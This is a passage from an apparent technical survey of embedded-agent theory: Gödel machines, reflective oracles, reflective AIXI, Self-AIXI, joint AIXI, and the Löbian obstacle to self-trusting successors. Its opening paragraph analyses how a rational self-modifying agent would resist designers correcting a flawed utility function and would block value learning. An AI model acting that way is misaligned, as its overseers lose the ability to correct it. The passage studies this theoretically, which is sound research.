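Preserving the original function is not always desirable either. If the designers made a mistake in it, a realistic agent will resist correction. If they intended the function to change as the agent learns what people value, the agent will want to stop that learning. It may also remove a routine that makes it explore, because exploration usually lowers expected utility.

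### The Gödel machine's rule

A Gödel machine values the future realistically, because its target theorem uses the present utility function to evaluate a rewrite. In the two-step example, the theorem would have to state that 0.8 is greater than 1.6, which a sound system cannot prove. This is a problem for the designers if they discover a mistake in the utility function, because the machine will use the faulty function to judge the corrected one.

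The realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, so no change can improve it, and the theorem guarantees only that changes do no harm. A Gödel machine normally starts with a poor problem solver and uses the same comparison to choose rewrites that improve it. The realistic agent may also accept a change that makes no difference, whereas the Gödel machine's standard target theorem requires a proven gain.

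Orseau thought this requirement would take a great deal of computation. He told MIRI that Levin search only has to run each candidate program, while a Gödel machine has to search for a proof about each one. Very roughly, he said, this turns an exponential search into a doubly exponential one. He suggested limiting the proofs to simulations of the future up to some horizon, but noted that the result would start to look like an approximation of AIXI.

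For their theorem about realistic agents, Everitt and colleagues also assume that percepts do not depend on how the agent has modified itself. This assumption, which Schmidhuber does not make for the Gödel machine, excludes the Simpleton Gambit. Suppose someone who can read the two-step robot's code offers it a utility of 1 at the second step, measured by its original function, if it installs the function that always returns 1. By the original function, accepting is now worth 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 and refusing is worth 1.6. If a Gödel machine can prove that the offer is genuine and has time to act on the proof, Schmidhuber's rule allows it to give up its goal.

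## Universal agents that predict their own actions

Orseau and Ring's last model places the whole agent inside the world but includes almost no theory of learning. Other researchers kept AIXI's way of learning and planning but enlarged its set of hypotheses. They wanted an agent that could consider worlds containing equally powerful agents, and eventually worlds containing itself.

### A learner missing from its own hypotheses

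Solomonoff's convergence theorem assumes that the learning problem is realizable, meaning that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. AIXI's problem is not realizable if its world contains another AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. In *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2015), Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor object that real agents cannot be more powerful than the world they are part of.

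Adding computing power to the hypotheses doesn't help. If every program could consult a device that decides whether other programs halt, these new programs could compute the old mixture's predictions, but they couldn't compute the predictions of the mixture over the new programs. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the same problem arises for any device that always gives the same answer to the same question.

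The game of matching pennies shows what goes wrong when AIXI agents try to predict each other. Two AIXI agents repeatedly show one side of a coin each. The first earns 1 if the sides match, and the second earns 1 if they differ. To do well, the first agent has to predict the second, but it does not have access to the correct hypothesis, which is a program that runs the second AIXI. Even if it did, simulation would fail because the first agent would have to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on forever.

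Here too, the agents cannot both make fixed choices and predict each other perfectly. If the second agent is certain to show heads, the first shows heads too, and the second should have shown tails. In a single round, the only stable arrangement is for each agent to show heads with probability 1/2. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

Game theorists call the general difficulty the grain of truth problem, after work by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer in 1993. The task is to find a large class of policies that always contains a best reply for a player who knows only that the others use policies from the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The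 class contains every policy of the form "cooperate until step *t* or until the other player defects, then defect forever". Whatever a player believes about which of these policies it faces, its best reply has the same form. If the policy "copy the other player's last move" is added, the class no longer always contains a best reply.

### How a reflective oracle works

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions for a program. A question to a reflective oracle names a program *T*, an input *x* and a probability *p*, and asks whether *T*, given *x*, prints 1 with a probability above *p*. *T* may flip coins, and it may consult the same oracle. The oracle has to follow these rules:

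- If the probability is above *p*, the answer is always yes.
- If the probability is below *p*, the answer is always no.
- If the probability is exactly *p*, the answer may be random.

The obvious problem is a program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The program queries the oracle about whether the probability that the program prints 1 is above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always print 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always print 1, so the oracle would be wrong either way.

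If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, the program prints 1 with probability 1 − *q*. When *q* is above 1/2, the program prints 1 less than half the time, so the rules require the oracle to answer no every time, which contradicts the assumption. A *q* below 1/2 fails in the same way. When *q* is exactly 1/2, the program prints 1 exactly half the time, and the third rule allows a random answer. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question with a fair coin flip.

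A program can still locate a probability to within about a thousandth by asking ten questions, first about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. But it can never confirm that a probability is exactly 1/2, which the contrarian would need to know to cause a contradiction.

The oracle also handles programs that may never finish. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses an oracle that has a cutoff somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8 and answers as though the program printed 1 with that probability. The remaining probability is assigned to printing 0, so the two probabilities sum to 1.

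This makes it possible for a universal mixture to belong to its own class. The ordinary Solomonoff prior can't do so because of the denominator in each prediction. Wyeth and colleagues write a program that has access to its own source code and queries the oracle for the denominator, which is the probability that this same program gives to the history so far. The program never runs itself and queries the oracle only about shorter histories, so there is no endless regress. The resulting predictor belongs to the class and gives every program in it at least its prior weight.

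### Building the oracle

The first proof that reflective oracles exist used a fixed-point theorem and gave no way to construct one. Leike and colleagues found a construction that converges in the limit:

1. List all possible questions and take the first *k*.
2. Write a table that gives each of these questions a probability of the answer yes, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−*k*).
3. Run the programs in these questions for *k* steps, using the table as their oracle, and check whether any entry breaks the rules.
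4. If the table passes, extend it to *k* + 1 questions with finer rounding. If no extension passes, go back and try another table.

Each size has only finitely many tables, so the search can return to it only finitely many times. Every entry eventually stops changing, although an observer can't tell when. The first ten questions alone have about 10^30 possible tables.

Leike and colleagues prove that, despite such knowledge, a reflective oracle can't determine for every program whether it halts. If it could, a contrarian program could use that ability to calculate how often the oracle answers yes to a question about the program's output, without asking the oracle that question. The program could then print the opposite with certainty, leaving the oracle no consistent answer.

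### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein and colleagues built a version of AIXI whose hypotheses are programs with access to a reflective oracle. According to the abstracts in MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* (2015), agents of this kind treat other agents as an ordinary part of the environment and play a Nash equilibrium when they meet. The oracle's random answers provide the random choices the equilibrium needs.

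The agent also uses the oracle to choose actions. Suppose a robot values its left lever at 0.6 and its right lever at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. It describes a program that prints 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.55, and asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. The answer is yes, so the robot pulls the left lever. If the values were equal, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and the oracle could answer at random, but either lever would then be a correct choice. An ordinary program that approximates AIXI can run forever without choosing when two actions tie like this.

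Leike and colleagues prove that this method yields an optimal policy for every environment in the class, including the mixture. A program with the oracle can therefore run reflective AIXI, and the agent's hypotheses include worlds that contain other agents like it, or modified versions of them. In the debate about Bensinger's anvil, one reply was that identical AIXI*tl* robots can't fully model one another, but this doesn't apply to reflective AIXI.

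Wyeth and Hutter regard reflective AIXI as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. Since some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, the agent has an anytime algorithm that works without a tolerance for slightly suboptimal actions. Nobody has shown that AIXI has one. But reflective AIXI is still Cartesian in one respect, because each of its hypotheses takes its next action as an outside input, even though it can model its twin's calculation as part of the world.

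### Playing against equals

Two players who know each other's policies can use the oracle to find an equilibrium, but learning one is harder. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players in a repeated game with known rewards come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium if each gives the others' actual policies positive probability. The 2016 paper stated that reflective oracles meet this condition. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of that paper's three authors, say it did not construct the necessary class of policies or give a proof, and they supply both. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the next reward will eventually show heads and tails about half the time each.

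A well-known objection to results of this kind comes from Dean Foster and Peyton Young, who showed in 2001 that tiny random changes to the rewards almost always prevent the players from learning to predict each other. A rational player mixes heads and tails only if both have exactly the same expected value, and a random change almost always breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues answer that arbitrary changes to the rewards are not possible in their setting. The oracle also decides how to assign the missing probability of programs that never finish, which gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make the two values exactly equal. This answers the mathematical objection, but it makes the equilibrium depend on a very convenient feature of the oracle.

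Bayesian players who don't know the game can fail to approach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues give both players of matching pennies a dogmatic prior like the one that kept AIXI pulling a single lever. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so their average rewards are 2/3 and 1/3. Each could exploit the other, but their priors deter them from trying, so they never approach an equilibrium.

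Thompson sampling avoids this trap because its randomness eventually makes a player test the alternatives. Leike and colleagues prove that when players using Thompson sampling play any computable game, even one they don't know, the probability that a player's policy is within ε of its best reply approaches 1 for any tolerance ε. The guarantee covers only histories that occur, since the players learn nothing about situations they never enter. The 2025 paper extends the construction to more than two symbols and lets one oracle handle both actions and percepts, which may come from different alphabets.

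All these results require the players to share one oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, because the rules leave open how to treat programs that don't finish. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that separate players use the same one, although they suggest the assumption might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It is much easier to accept when one agent uses an oracle to predict both itself and its environment.

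### Self-AIXI

Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues introduced such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. AIXI's definition specifies how it will choose later actions, whereas Self-AIXI is uncertain about its own policy and learns about it from its past behavior, much as AIXI learns about the environment. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes Self-AIXI as predicting its own future behavior instead of searching through all future action sequences.

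The agent has two mixtures. One, ξ, predicts percepts, and the other, ζ, predicts the agent's actions. Without discounting, the value of an action *a* after a history *h* is

V(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) · [ r + Σ_a′ ζ(a′ | h a e) · V(h a e, a′) ]

Here *r* is the reward in the percept *e*, and *a′* is the action that follows *e*. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value. This formula averages over *a′*, whereas AIXI's takes the maximum, so Self-AIXI optimizes only its immediate action and predicts its later ones.

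Suppose a robot has to enter one of two rooms and then pull one lever. In the left room, one lever gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0. In the right room, both give 0.6. The robot knows these rewards. AIXI would go left and get a reward of 1. Self-AIXI may at first expect to pull each lever with probability 1/2. It then values the left room at 0.5 and goes right. If it expected to pull the better lever 90% of the time, it would value the left room at 0.9 and go left.

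The robot is wrong to expect that it would choose badly in the left room, because there it would compare the two levers and pull the better one. But as long as it keeps going to the right, it may never observe this. So even if an agent accurately predicts its own actions along the path it takes, that doesn't guarantee it will choose well between paths.

The 2023 paper argues that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's under certain conditions. The agent's actual policy must be among those that ζ considers, just as the true environment must be among those that ξ considers. The paper also assumes that the agent behaves reasonably in histories its own policy would not produce. Wyeth and colleagues point out that Catt and colleagues did not construct a class of policies that meets the first condition, and they use a reflective oracle to construct one. The assumption about reasonable behavior,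 which Wyeth and colleagues call technical and slightly unnatural, remains unproved for every combination of policies and environments.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* repairs this differently, by letting Self-AIXI take an occasional random action, as the paper's own agent AIQI does. The robot would then sometimes enter the left room and see what it does there. The paper proves that this version of Self-AIXI performs within a tolerance of the best possible in the long run, without the 2023 paper's extra assumptions. Like BayesExp, it will sometimes explore in dangerous ways.

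### Joint AIXI

Self-AIXI's prior treats the agent and its environment as independent, because it weights each policy-environment pair by the policy's weight times the environment's weight. A more direct way to put AIXI inside its world is to drop this assumption and use the universal distribution to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that print the agent's actions as well as its percepts.

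Predicting its own actions changes how an agent reasons about a choice. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. The first predicts that the agent will press a lever with probability 0.8 and that a press earns 1. The second predicts a press with probability 0.2 and that a press earns nothing. AIXI values a press at 0.5, because it receives its actions as inputs and does not treat them as evidence. Joint AIXI values it at 0.8, because a press would be evidence for the first hypothesis. This is a form of evidential decision theory, in which an agent prefers the action that would be the best news about the world.

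Joint AIXI's learning problem is unrealizable because the agent picks the action with the highest value rather than sampling from its own predictions. Wyeth and Hutter had no useful guarantee about how such actions would relate to the agent's predictions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions.

In Wyeth and Hutter's test environment, each percept is a copy of the agent's last action, which is either 0 or 1. AIXI learns this easily. If the copying program is 10 bits long, AIXI's mixture gives the correct percepts a total probability of at least 2^(−10), however long the history becomes. For joint AIXI, they prove that some sequence of actions drives this probability to zero.

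The proof relies on a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane. It describes a sequence in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, but the Solomonoff prior never reliably assigns a high probability to the repetition. An adversary chooses the other bits based on the prior's forecasts. If the prior gives the correct bit a probability of at most 0.9 at 100 of the steps, it gives the whole sequence a probability below 0.00003, and the theorem shows that such failures never stop.

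Normalization solves this problem by removing the probability that the Solomonoff prior reserves for the data ending and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. If the correct percept has a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.001, their normalized probabilities are about 0.999 and 0.001. Wyeth and Hutter prove that after normalization, the probability of the correct percept converges to 1 in any deterministic environment that AIXI considers, whatever the actions are, as long as the history never ends. It follows that the original predictor fell short of certainty because it kept assigning probability to the sequence ending, not to the wrong percept.

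Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open. Their positive result also gives no bound on the total error, unlike the corresponding theorem for AIXI. The adversary's sequence may be one that joint AIXI would never choose, so neither the failure nor the repair shows how well joint AIXI would behave when it picks its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that these difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs.

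### Learning a rule about half of the data

A reflective oracle removes the difficulty with randomness. Kusum studied rules that cover only some bits of a sequence, such as "every even bit repeats the previous one" or "every even bit is 1 with probability 0.7". The other bits may follow any pattern, including one that no program can generate.

Kusum's proof compares the predictor with a rival that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The two can therefore differ only where the rule applies. An ordinary universal mixture could not include this rival among its hypotheses, because no hypothesis can compute the mixture's forecasts. With a reflective oracle, a hypothesis can compute them, so the predictor can include the rival and give it a positive weight. This weight limits how much the rival can outperform the predictor.

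If *K* is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule, the expected sum of the predictor's squared errors on the bits it covers is at most

(K + C) · ln 2 / 2

where *C* is a constant that does not depend on the rule. For a rule of 100 bits, the bound is about 35 plus a constant, however long the data continue.

A computable environment is a rule of this kind, since it gives probabilities for percepts and leaves the actions open. A joint predictor with a reflective oracle will therefore learn any such environment along the history that occurs, even if an adversary picks the actions. Kusum notes that the question about the ordinary predictor remains open. Accurate prediction along one history also doesn't ensure that the agent chooses well.

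### Universes that include the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues, most of them at Google, combines joint prediction with reflective oracles and applies them to groups of agents. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a universe, a single description of how the agent, its environment and any other agents behave, including how they learn. The agent gives simpler universes more weight, predicts both its percepts and its own actions, and bases its choices on these predictions.

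Because a single hypothesis covers both the agent and others, the agent's beliefs about itself and about them are connected. Two agents may behave alike because they are copies of the same model, or because they found the same solution to a problem. A simplicity prior favors such universes. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits, a universe with two unrelated agents of that size needs about 2,000 bits. A universe with two copies of one agent needs about 1,020 if the instruction to use the program twice takes 20 bits, so its prior weight is about 2^980 times as large. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a Solomonoff-style prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

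This matters most in the prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one agent. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let *s* be the agent's probability that the other player will make the same choice. Cooperating then has an expected value of 3*s*, and defecting has an expected value of *s* + 5(1 − *s*). Cooperation is better if *s* is above 5/7, or about 0.71, so an agent that is sure it faces its copy cooperates.

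Under causal decision theory, this reasoning is mistaken, because an action should be evaluated by its effects and one player's choice does not cause the other's. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does, so the classical recommendation is to defect. Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning is correct for an agent that is part of its world. They show mathematically what such agents do, but mathematics can't establish which decision theory is right.

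New kinds of equilibrium have been defined for these agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its behavior is related to that of others. In an embedded equilibrium, the beliefs about how the agents' behavior is related are also true. The main result on learning is that the agents converge to within any tolerance of a subjective embedded equilibrium if their hypotheses include the true universe. The universal version meets this condition by using reflective oracles, and its hypotheses include all computable universes. Its agents can then predict one another consistently, at any depth of reasoning about each other's reasoning.

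The convergence theorem does not guarantee cooperation. It allows agents to keep false beliefs about choices they never make, so an agent that expects the other player not to reciprocate cooperation may never test that belief. The result about shared information does not guarantee cooperation either, because any positive amount satisfies it. An agent that thinks the other player has a 55% chance of making the same choice has some shared information, but with the payoffs above it should still defect.

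*From AGI to ASI* says that this framework addresses two problems with AIXI: it can't consider itself part of its environment, and it can't consider other AIXI agents there. The claim seems right about the other agents, apart from the shared oracle. It is only partly right about AIXI itself, because being part of a physical world involves more than being predictable.

### Being predictable can be a weakness

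An agent whose behavior is part of the world can face a problem that AIXI never does. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, describes an agent that must choose one of several closed boxes, and a predictor that knows everything the agent knows about its own likely choice. With ten boxes, the predictor puts the reward in the first box that the agent thinks it has at most a 10% chance of choosing. The agent can work out where the reward is, but by its own estimate it has at least a 90% chance of choosing an empty box. Hoang concludes that an agent that is at all uncertain about its own decision cannot guarantee that it will make the choice it considers best.

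AIXI avoids this result only because its environment cannot respond to the probability AIXI assigns to an action. Hoang argues that this restriction does not hold for an embedded agent.

Reflective oracles seem to offer some protection too. Hoang's predictor must know whether a probability is exactly at the limit or slightly above it, and it cannot learn this from a reflective oracle. With two boxes, a predictor that relies on the oracle is like a player of matching pennies. If the agent chooses each box half the time, the predictor's answer can be random as well, and both boxes have the same expected value. The agent still often gets nothing, but it no longer passes up a box it knows to be better.

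### Damage, computing time and self-improvement

Self-AIXI drops one assumption that Bensinger criticized, that the agent will choose well later whatever happens to its computer. It predicts its later choices instead. Suppose a robot running Self-AIXI has overheated several times, and each time it pulled levers at random for a while. It can learn that high temperatures precede random actions. When it considers moving toward a heater, it will then take into account the reward those actions are likely to lose. Reflective AIXI does not gain this ability, because its formula keeps AIXI's maxima over later actions.

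But the robot learns about damage only as a pattern in its own behavior, so it must have survived similar damage before and have an intact record of the past. If heat alters that record, it alters the robot's evidence. As with AIXI, a blow that ends all percepts leaves nothing to learn from. The optimality results for these agents assume that the formula determines every action, so they don't cover a robot whose overheated processor sometimes overrides the formula. A universe in the sense of Meulemans and colleagues could describe the faulty processor and its effects, which is closer to what a naturalistic design requires, but predicting the fault correctly would not give the formula control over the actions that the fault produces.

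None of these agents has a realistic limit on computing time. A reflective oracle is computable only in the limit, so a robot could not wait for its final answers. Self-AIXI avoids AIXI's search through future actions, but its two mixtures still range over infinitely many programs. Thinking takes no time in any of these models, so the agents have no reason to weigh a quick decision against a slower, better one. Wyeth and Hutter call unlimited computation the main, serious limitation of reflective AIXI.

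They add that it is therefore unclear how reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement. Like AIXI, it has no use for a faster processor. A limited agent could gain a great deal from better hardware or a better algorithm, but it would have to judge a successor whose reasoning it could not carry out itself. Reflective oracles avoid that problem by letting every agent ask about the behavior of every other agent, whatever their levels of intelligence. A physical robot has no such oracle, so it needs some other reason to trust the program that will replace it.

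## Can a proof-seeking machine approve its own successor?

A Gödel machine switches to a new program only after proving that the switch will increase its expected utility. If the new program will also act on proofs, the machine has to show in advance that those future proofs will lead to good decisions. However, Löb's theorem limits what a machine can prove about the reliability of its own proofs.

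### Löb's theorem

According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024), Martin Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin about statements that assert their own provability. Löb's theorem applies to any formal system S that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. If S proves "if S proves A, then A", then S also proves A. So S can show that its proofs of A are trustworthy only when it can prove A anyway.

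The proof uses a self-referential sentence L, which states "if S proves L, then A". Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists. Assume that S proves "if S proves A, then A".

1. Suppose S proves L. Then S can also check this proof, and so prove that L is provable. Since L states that A follows from this, S proves A.
2. S can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so it proves "if L is provable, then A is provable".
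3. Together with the assumption, this gives a proof in S of "if L is provable, then A".
4. That statement is L, so S has now proved L.
5. S can check this proof too, so it proves that L is provable. By step 3, it then proves A.

If A is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the statement "if S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to "S is consistent". A system that proves its own consistency therefore also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

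### Why the parent cannot trust the successor

Suppose a robot performs an action only after proving, in a theory T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that thinks faster but uses the same theory and rule. The robot can read the successor's code and prove that the successor will perform an action only if T proves the action is safe. The robot still has to conclude that the action really is safe.

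The robot could check the successor's proofs line by line if it had them, but the successor will find them later, in situations the robot has not worked through. If the robot could foresee the successor's every choice, the successor would hardly be an improvement. The robot therefore needs T to prove that any action T proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it also proves that every action is safe, which would make T useless for choosing between actions.

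Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent approves building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

The draft's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains the reason for seeking proofs and not just tests. If every self-modification carries an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the total risk after 1,000 modifications is about 63%. A proof adds no such risk at each step, provided that its axioms are true. The announcement acknowledges that a realistic AI would work very differently, and compares the research to describing a perfect chess player with unlimited computing power, which is far from building a chess computer but shows an understanding of the game.

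A commenter doubted that the work would ever be relevant, arguing that there are so many possible models of a self-improving AI that one might as well study the Chinese economy, which also improves itself. The reply was that research has to start with some exact model, and that AIXI had been useful in the same way because it let critics state precisely what they disliked about it, including the anvil problem.

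The obstacle also affects much smaller decisions than building a successor. In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, Weaver (2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in the machine's own formal system. The assistant reports that it has proved a statement that would permit some action. The machine cannot act until it has obtained the proof and checked it line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. If the machine can show that a proof exists but the proof is far too long to write down, it cannot act on that knowledge either.

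Designers could fix both cases by letting the machine treat "A is provable" as equivalent to A when it decides whether to act, but this is not enough in general. Suppose the machine shows that, for every step *n*, it can prove that its arm stays within a safe zone at step *n*. It may still be unable to prove that the arm always stays there. Weaver shows that every consistent system with enough arithmetic has gaps of this kind.

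### An agent that checks suggestions

Fallenstein and Soares looked for the exact step at which an agent's argument for a successor fails. Their agent has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for every observation, and a suggester, a clever program that the designers do not fully trust. To propose a different action, the suggester must supply a proof in the theory T that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. If a verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the suggested action, and otherwise it takes the default. The default can be to do nothing, which is unlikely to destroy the world, while the suggester searches for more useful actions.

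The agent makes one observation and takes one action. This action includes everything the agent sets in motion, from moving an arm to installing new software, so leaving the software unchanged is just one more option. Suppose the suggester proposes a rewrite that will leave a new suggester-verifier agent in charge, with its own fallback policy and a theory T′. The old agent can justify the rewrite if T proves three things:

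1. The value of the rewrite is the average value of what the new agent will do after each possible observation. This average includes the possibility that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that the new agent never acts as designed.
2. The rewrite would be at least as good as the old default even if the new agent always followed its new fallback policy.
3. After every observation, the new agent does at least as well as its new fallback policy would.

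Suppose there is a 1% chance that the boundary breaks down, an outcome worth 0, and that the new fallback policy is worth 0.6 if the boundary holds. If the new agent never does worse than its fallback, the rewrite is worth at least 0.99 · 0.6 = 0.594, compared with 0.5 for the old default.

The first two conditions concern the world. The third requires the old agent to infer that what T′ proves about alternatives to the fallback is true, because the new verifier departs from the fallback only when it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. People can accept the original agent because they believe that T is sound, but the agent cannot use the same argument for a successor with the same theory. If T and T′ were the same and T proved the required statement, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, and therefore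 that no policy is worse than the fallback.

### The button that is never pressed

Designers could add the missing trust as an axiom, but the theory would then be inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares also illustrate the harm without formal logic, using an example they call the procrastination paradox.

An agent wants a button to be pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it does nothing now, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a valid argument that the button will get pressed anyway. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that waiting does no harm. Every later version of the agent reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

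Every step of this argument looks reasonable except the trust in the later version's argument, which relies on the next version's argument, and so on without end. The example also requires an unlimited future and no penalty for delay. If each step of waiting reduced utility, or a known deadline forced the last version to press, waiting forever would no longer look harmless.

Suppose the agent's theory is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, without the additional axiom, and its fallback is to press the button. The agent cannot prove that waiting is harmless, so it presses. Here the Löbian obstacle protects the agent from the paradox, and any remedy for the obstacle has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

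### Seven rewrites, or a chain without end

A theory that cannot prove its own soundness can still prove the soundness of a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC. T₁ consists of T₀ and axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same kind of axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that a successor using T₆ will act well, and this successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify an eighth in this way.

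A larger starting number allows more rewrites, but still only finitely many. Even an agent that trusts every Tₙ would have to give its successor one particular Tₙ, and the number would fall from there. Each successor also has a weaker theory than its parent, so an agent meant to become more capable can prove less after every rewrite.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already constructed two chains that never end. In one, each theory accepts what the next one proves, provided that a certain number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. Checking one number is easy, so the condition never blocks a rewrite. But the theories cannot prove that the condition holds for every *n*, which keeps them from proving their own consistency. Unfortunately, they also prove that some number does encode such a proof, which is presumably false.

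A later construction by Fallenstein uses only sound theories but restricts the trust between them. Each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is right about statements of the form "for every *k*, ψ(*k*)", where a program can check ψ for each *k*. One example is "for every *k*, the AI has not destroyed the world by step *k*". The index *n* now increases with each rewrite, so an agent can approve rewrites forever. The statement "somebody presses the button at some step" does not have this form, because no finite check could refute it.

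Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of expected utilities can have the right form if later steps count for less. Suppose the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and utility at each step is between 0 and 1. The claim that a new plan is at least as good as an old one then becomes an infinite list of finite checks. For every choice of a cutoff for each plan, the new plan's utility up to its cutoff, plus the most utility it could gain afterwards, must be at least the old plan's utility up to its cutoff.

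If the new plan is worse, one of these checks fails. Suppose the new plan is worth 0.5 and the old one 0.6. After five steps the remaining weights add up to about 0.03, so the left side is at most 0.53 and the right side at least 0.57. Finitely many calculations are therefore enough to refute the claim.

This method requires utilities and weights that a program can compute exactly as fractions, which a realistic model of the world may not provide. Fallenstein and Soares regard it as a partial solution. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's announcement mentions a further gap for agents with limited computing time. Such agents cannot maximize, and accepting any successor that is good enough is too weak a rule. The announcement calls Schmidhuber's criterion for switching "underspecified".

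### Does the obstacle stop the Gödel machine?

In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, a Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain the same kind of agent. They conclude that it runs into the Löbian obstacle whenever it considers becoming another Gödel machine with the same theory, because it cannot prove that theory consistent. It could only approve successors with weaker theories.

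They also raise a less obvious objection. The target theorem states that switching is better than carrying on, and carrying on means acting on proofs in the machine's own theory. The machine cannot prove this theory consistent, so it cannot rule out that carrying on would lead it to prove a contradiction and accept an arbitrary program as a result. That program could happen to be the best one of all. The machine therefore cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than carrying on. Schmidhuber's relaxed target theorem, which only requires the rewrite to be at least as good, has the same problem, because the arbitrary program might still be better than the rewrite.

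Schmidhuber holds that one proof of the target theorem covers all later rewrites. *2006* (2007), a short history of the field, extends the claim to rewrites that destroy the proof searcher. The claim concerns what a proof would establish if the machine found one and its axioms were sound. Löb's theorem bears on whether such a proof exists, so the claim does not answer the objection based on that theorem.

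The discussion in *AI reflection problem* contains a better defense. One participant noticed that the target theorem compares the old and new programs directly, which avoids some of the difficulties with Löb's theorem. Another asked why the successor's consistency should matter, since a rewrite is good if it has good consequences. The reply was that the machine cannot calculate those consequences without knowing whether the successor's theory is consistent, or at least how likely this is. A Gödel machine averages over possible states of the environment but not over whether mathematical statements are true.

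A direct comparison can still succeed if the machine does not need to know what its later proofs will lead to. In the lever example, the maximum reward per step and the minimum delay before another rewrite apply to every program, including one that the machine might accept because of a contradiction. The most the machine could earn by carrying on is therefore still less than it earns by pressing the lever. The second objection fails here because even the best possible rewrite would come too late. Fallenstein and Soares's simplified model has no such delay, which may be why they state the objection so generally.

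Schmidhuber's definitions also seem to allow a comparison in which the unknown future cancels out. Suppose the problem solver is idle, and a rewrite presses the lever for 1,000 steps while the proof searcher continues as before, then restores the memory to the state it would have had without the change. Suppose also that the presses have no lasting effect on the environment, and that the machine can prove that no other rewrite could start in the meantime. Both versions then have the same future, regardless of their theory, and the rewrite has earned about 1,000 more in reward.

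This does not work for a better proof searcher. Suppose a new searcher would find the same rewrites in half the time. Finding them sooner helps only if they are good, and if the theory were unsound, the machine would also make its mistakes sooner. To show that the change is worthwhile, the machine would apparently have to prove that its own target theorems are true. In Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, the benefit is therefore harder to prove than it seems. A proof may still be possible if the search continues at its old pace and the saved time goes to the problem solver.

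| Rewrite | What the machine has to prove | Does it have to trust its own theory? |
|---|---|---|
| A loop that repeats the best possible action | the maximum reward and a minimum delay before any other rewrite | no |
| A temporary improvement that restores the old software | the gain before the restoration, and an identical state afterward | no |
| A searcher that finds the same rewrites sooner | that those rewrites are beneficial | apparently yes |
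| A successor with a stronger theory | that the stronger theory's target theorems are true | yes |

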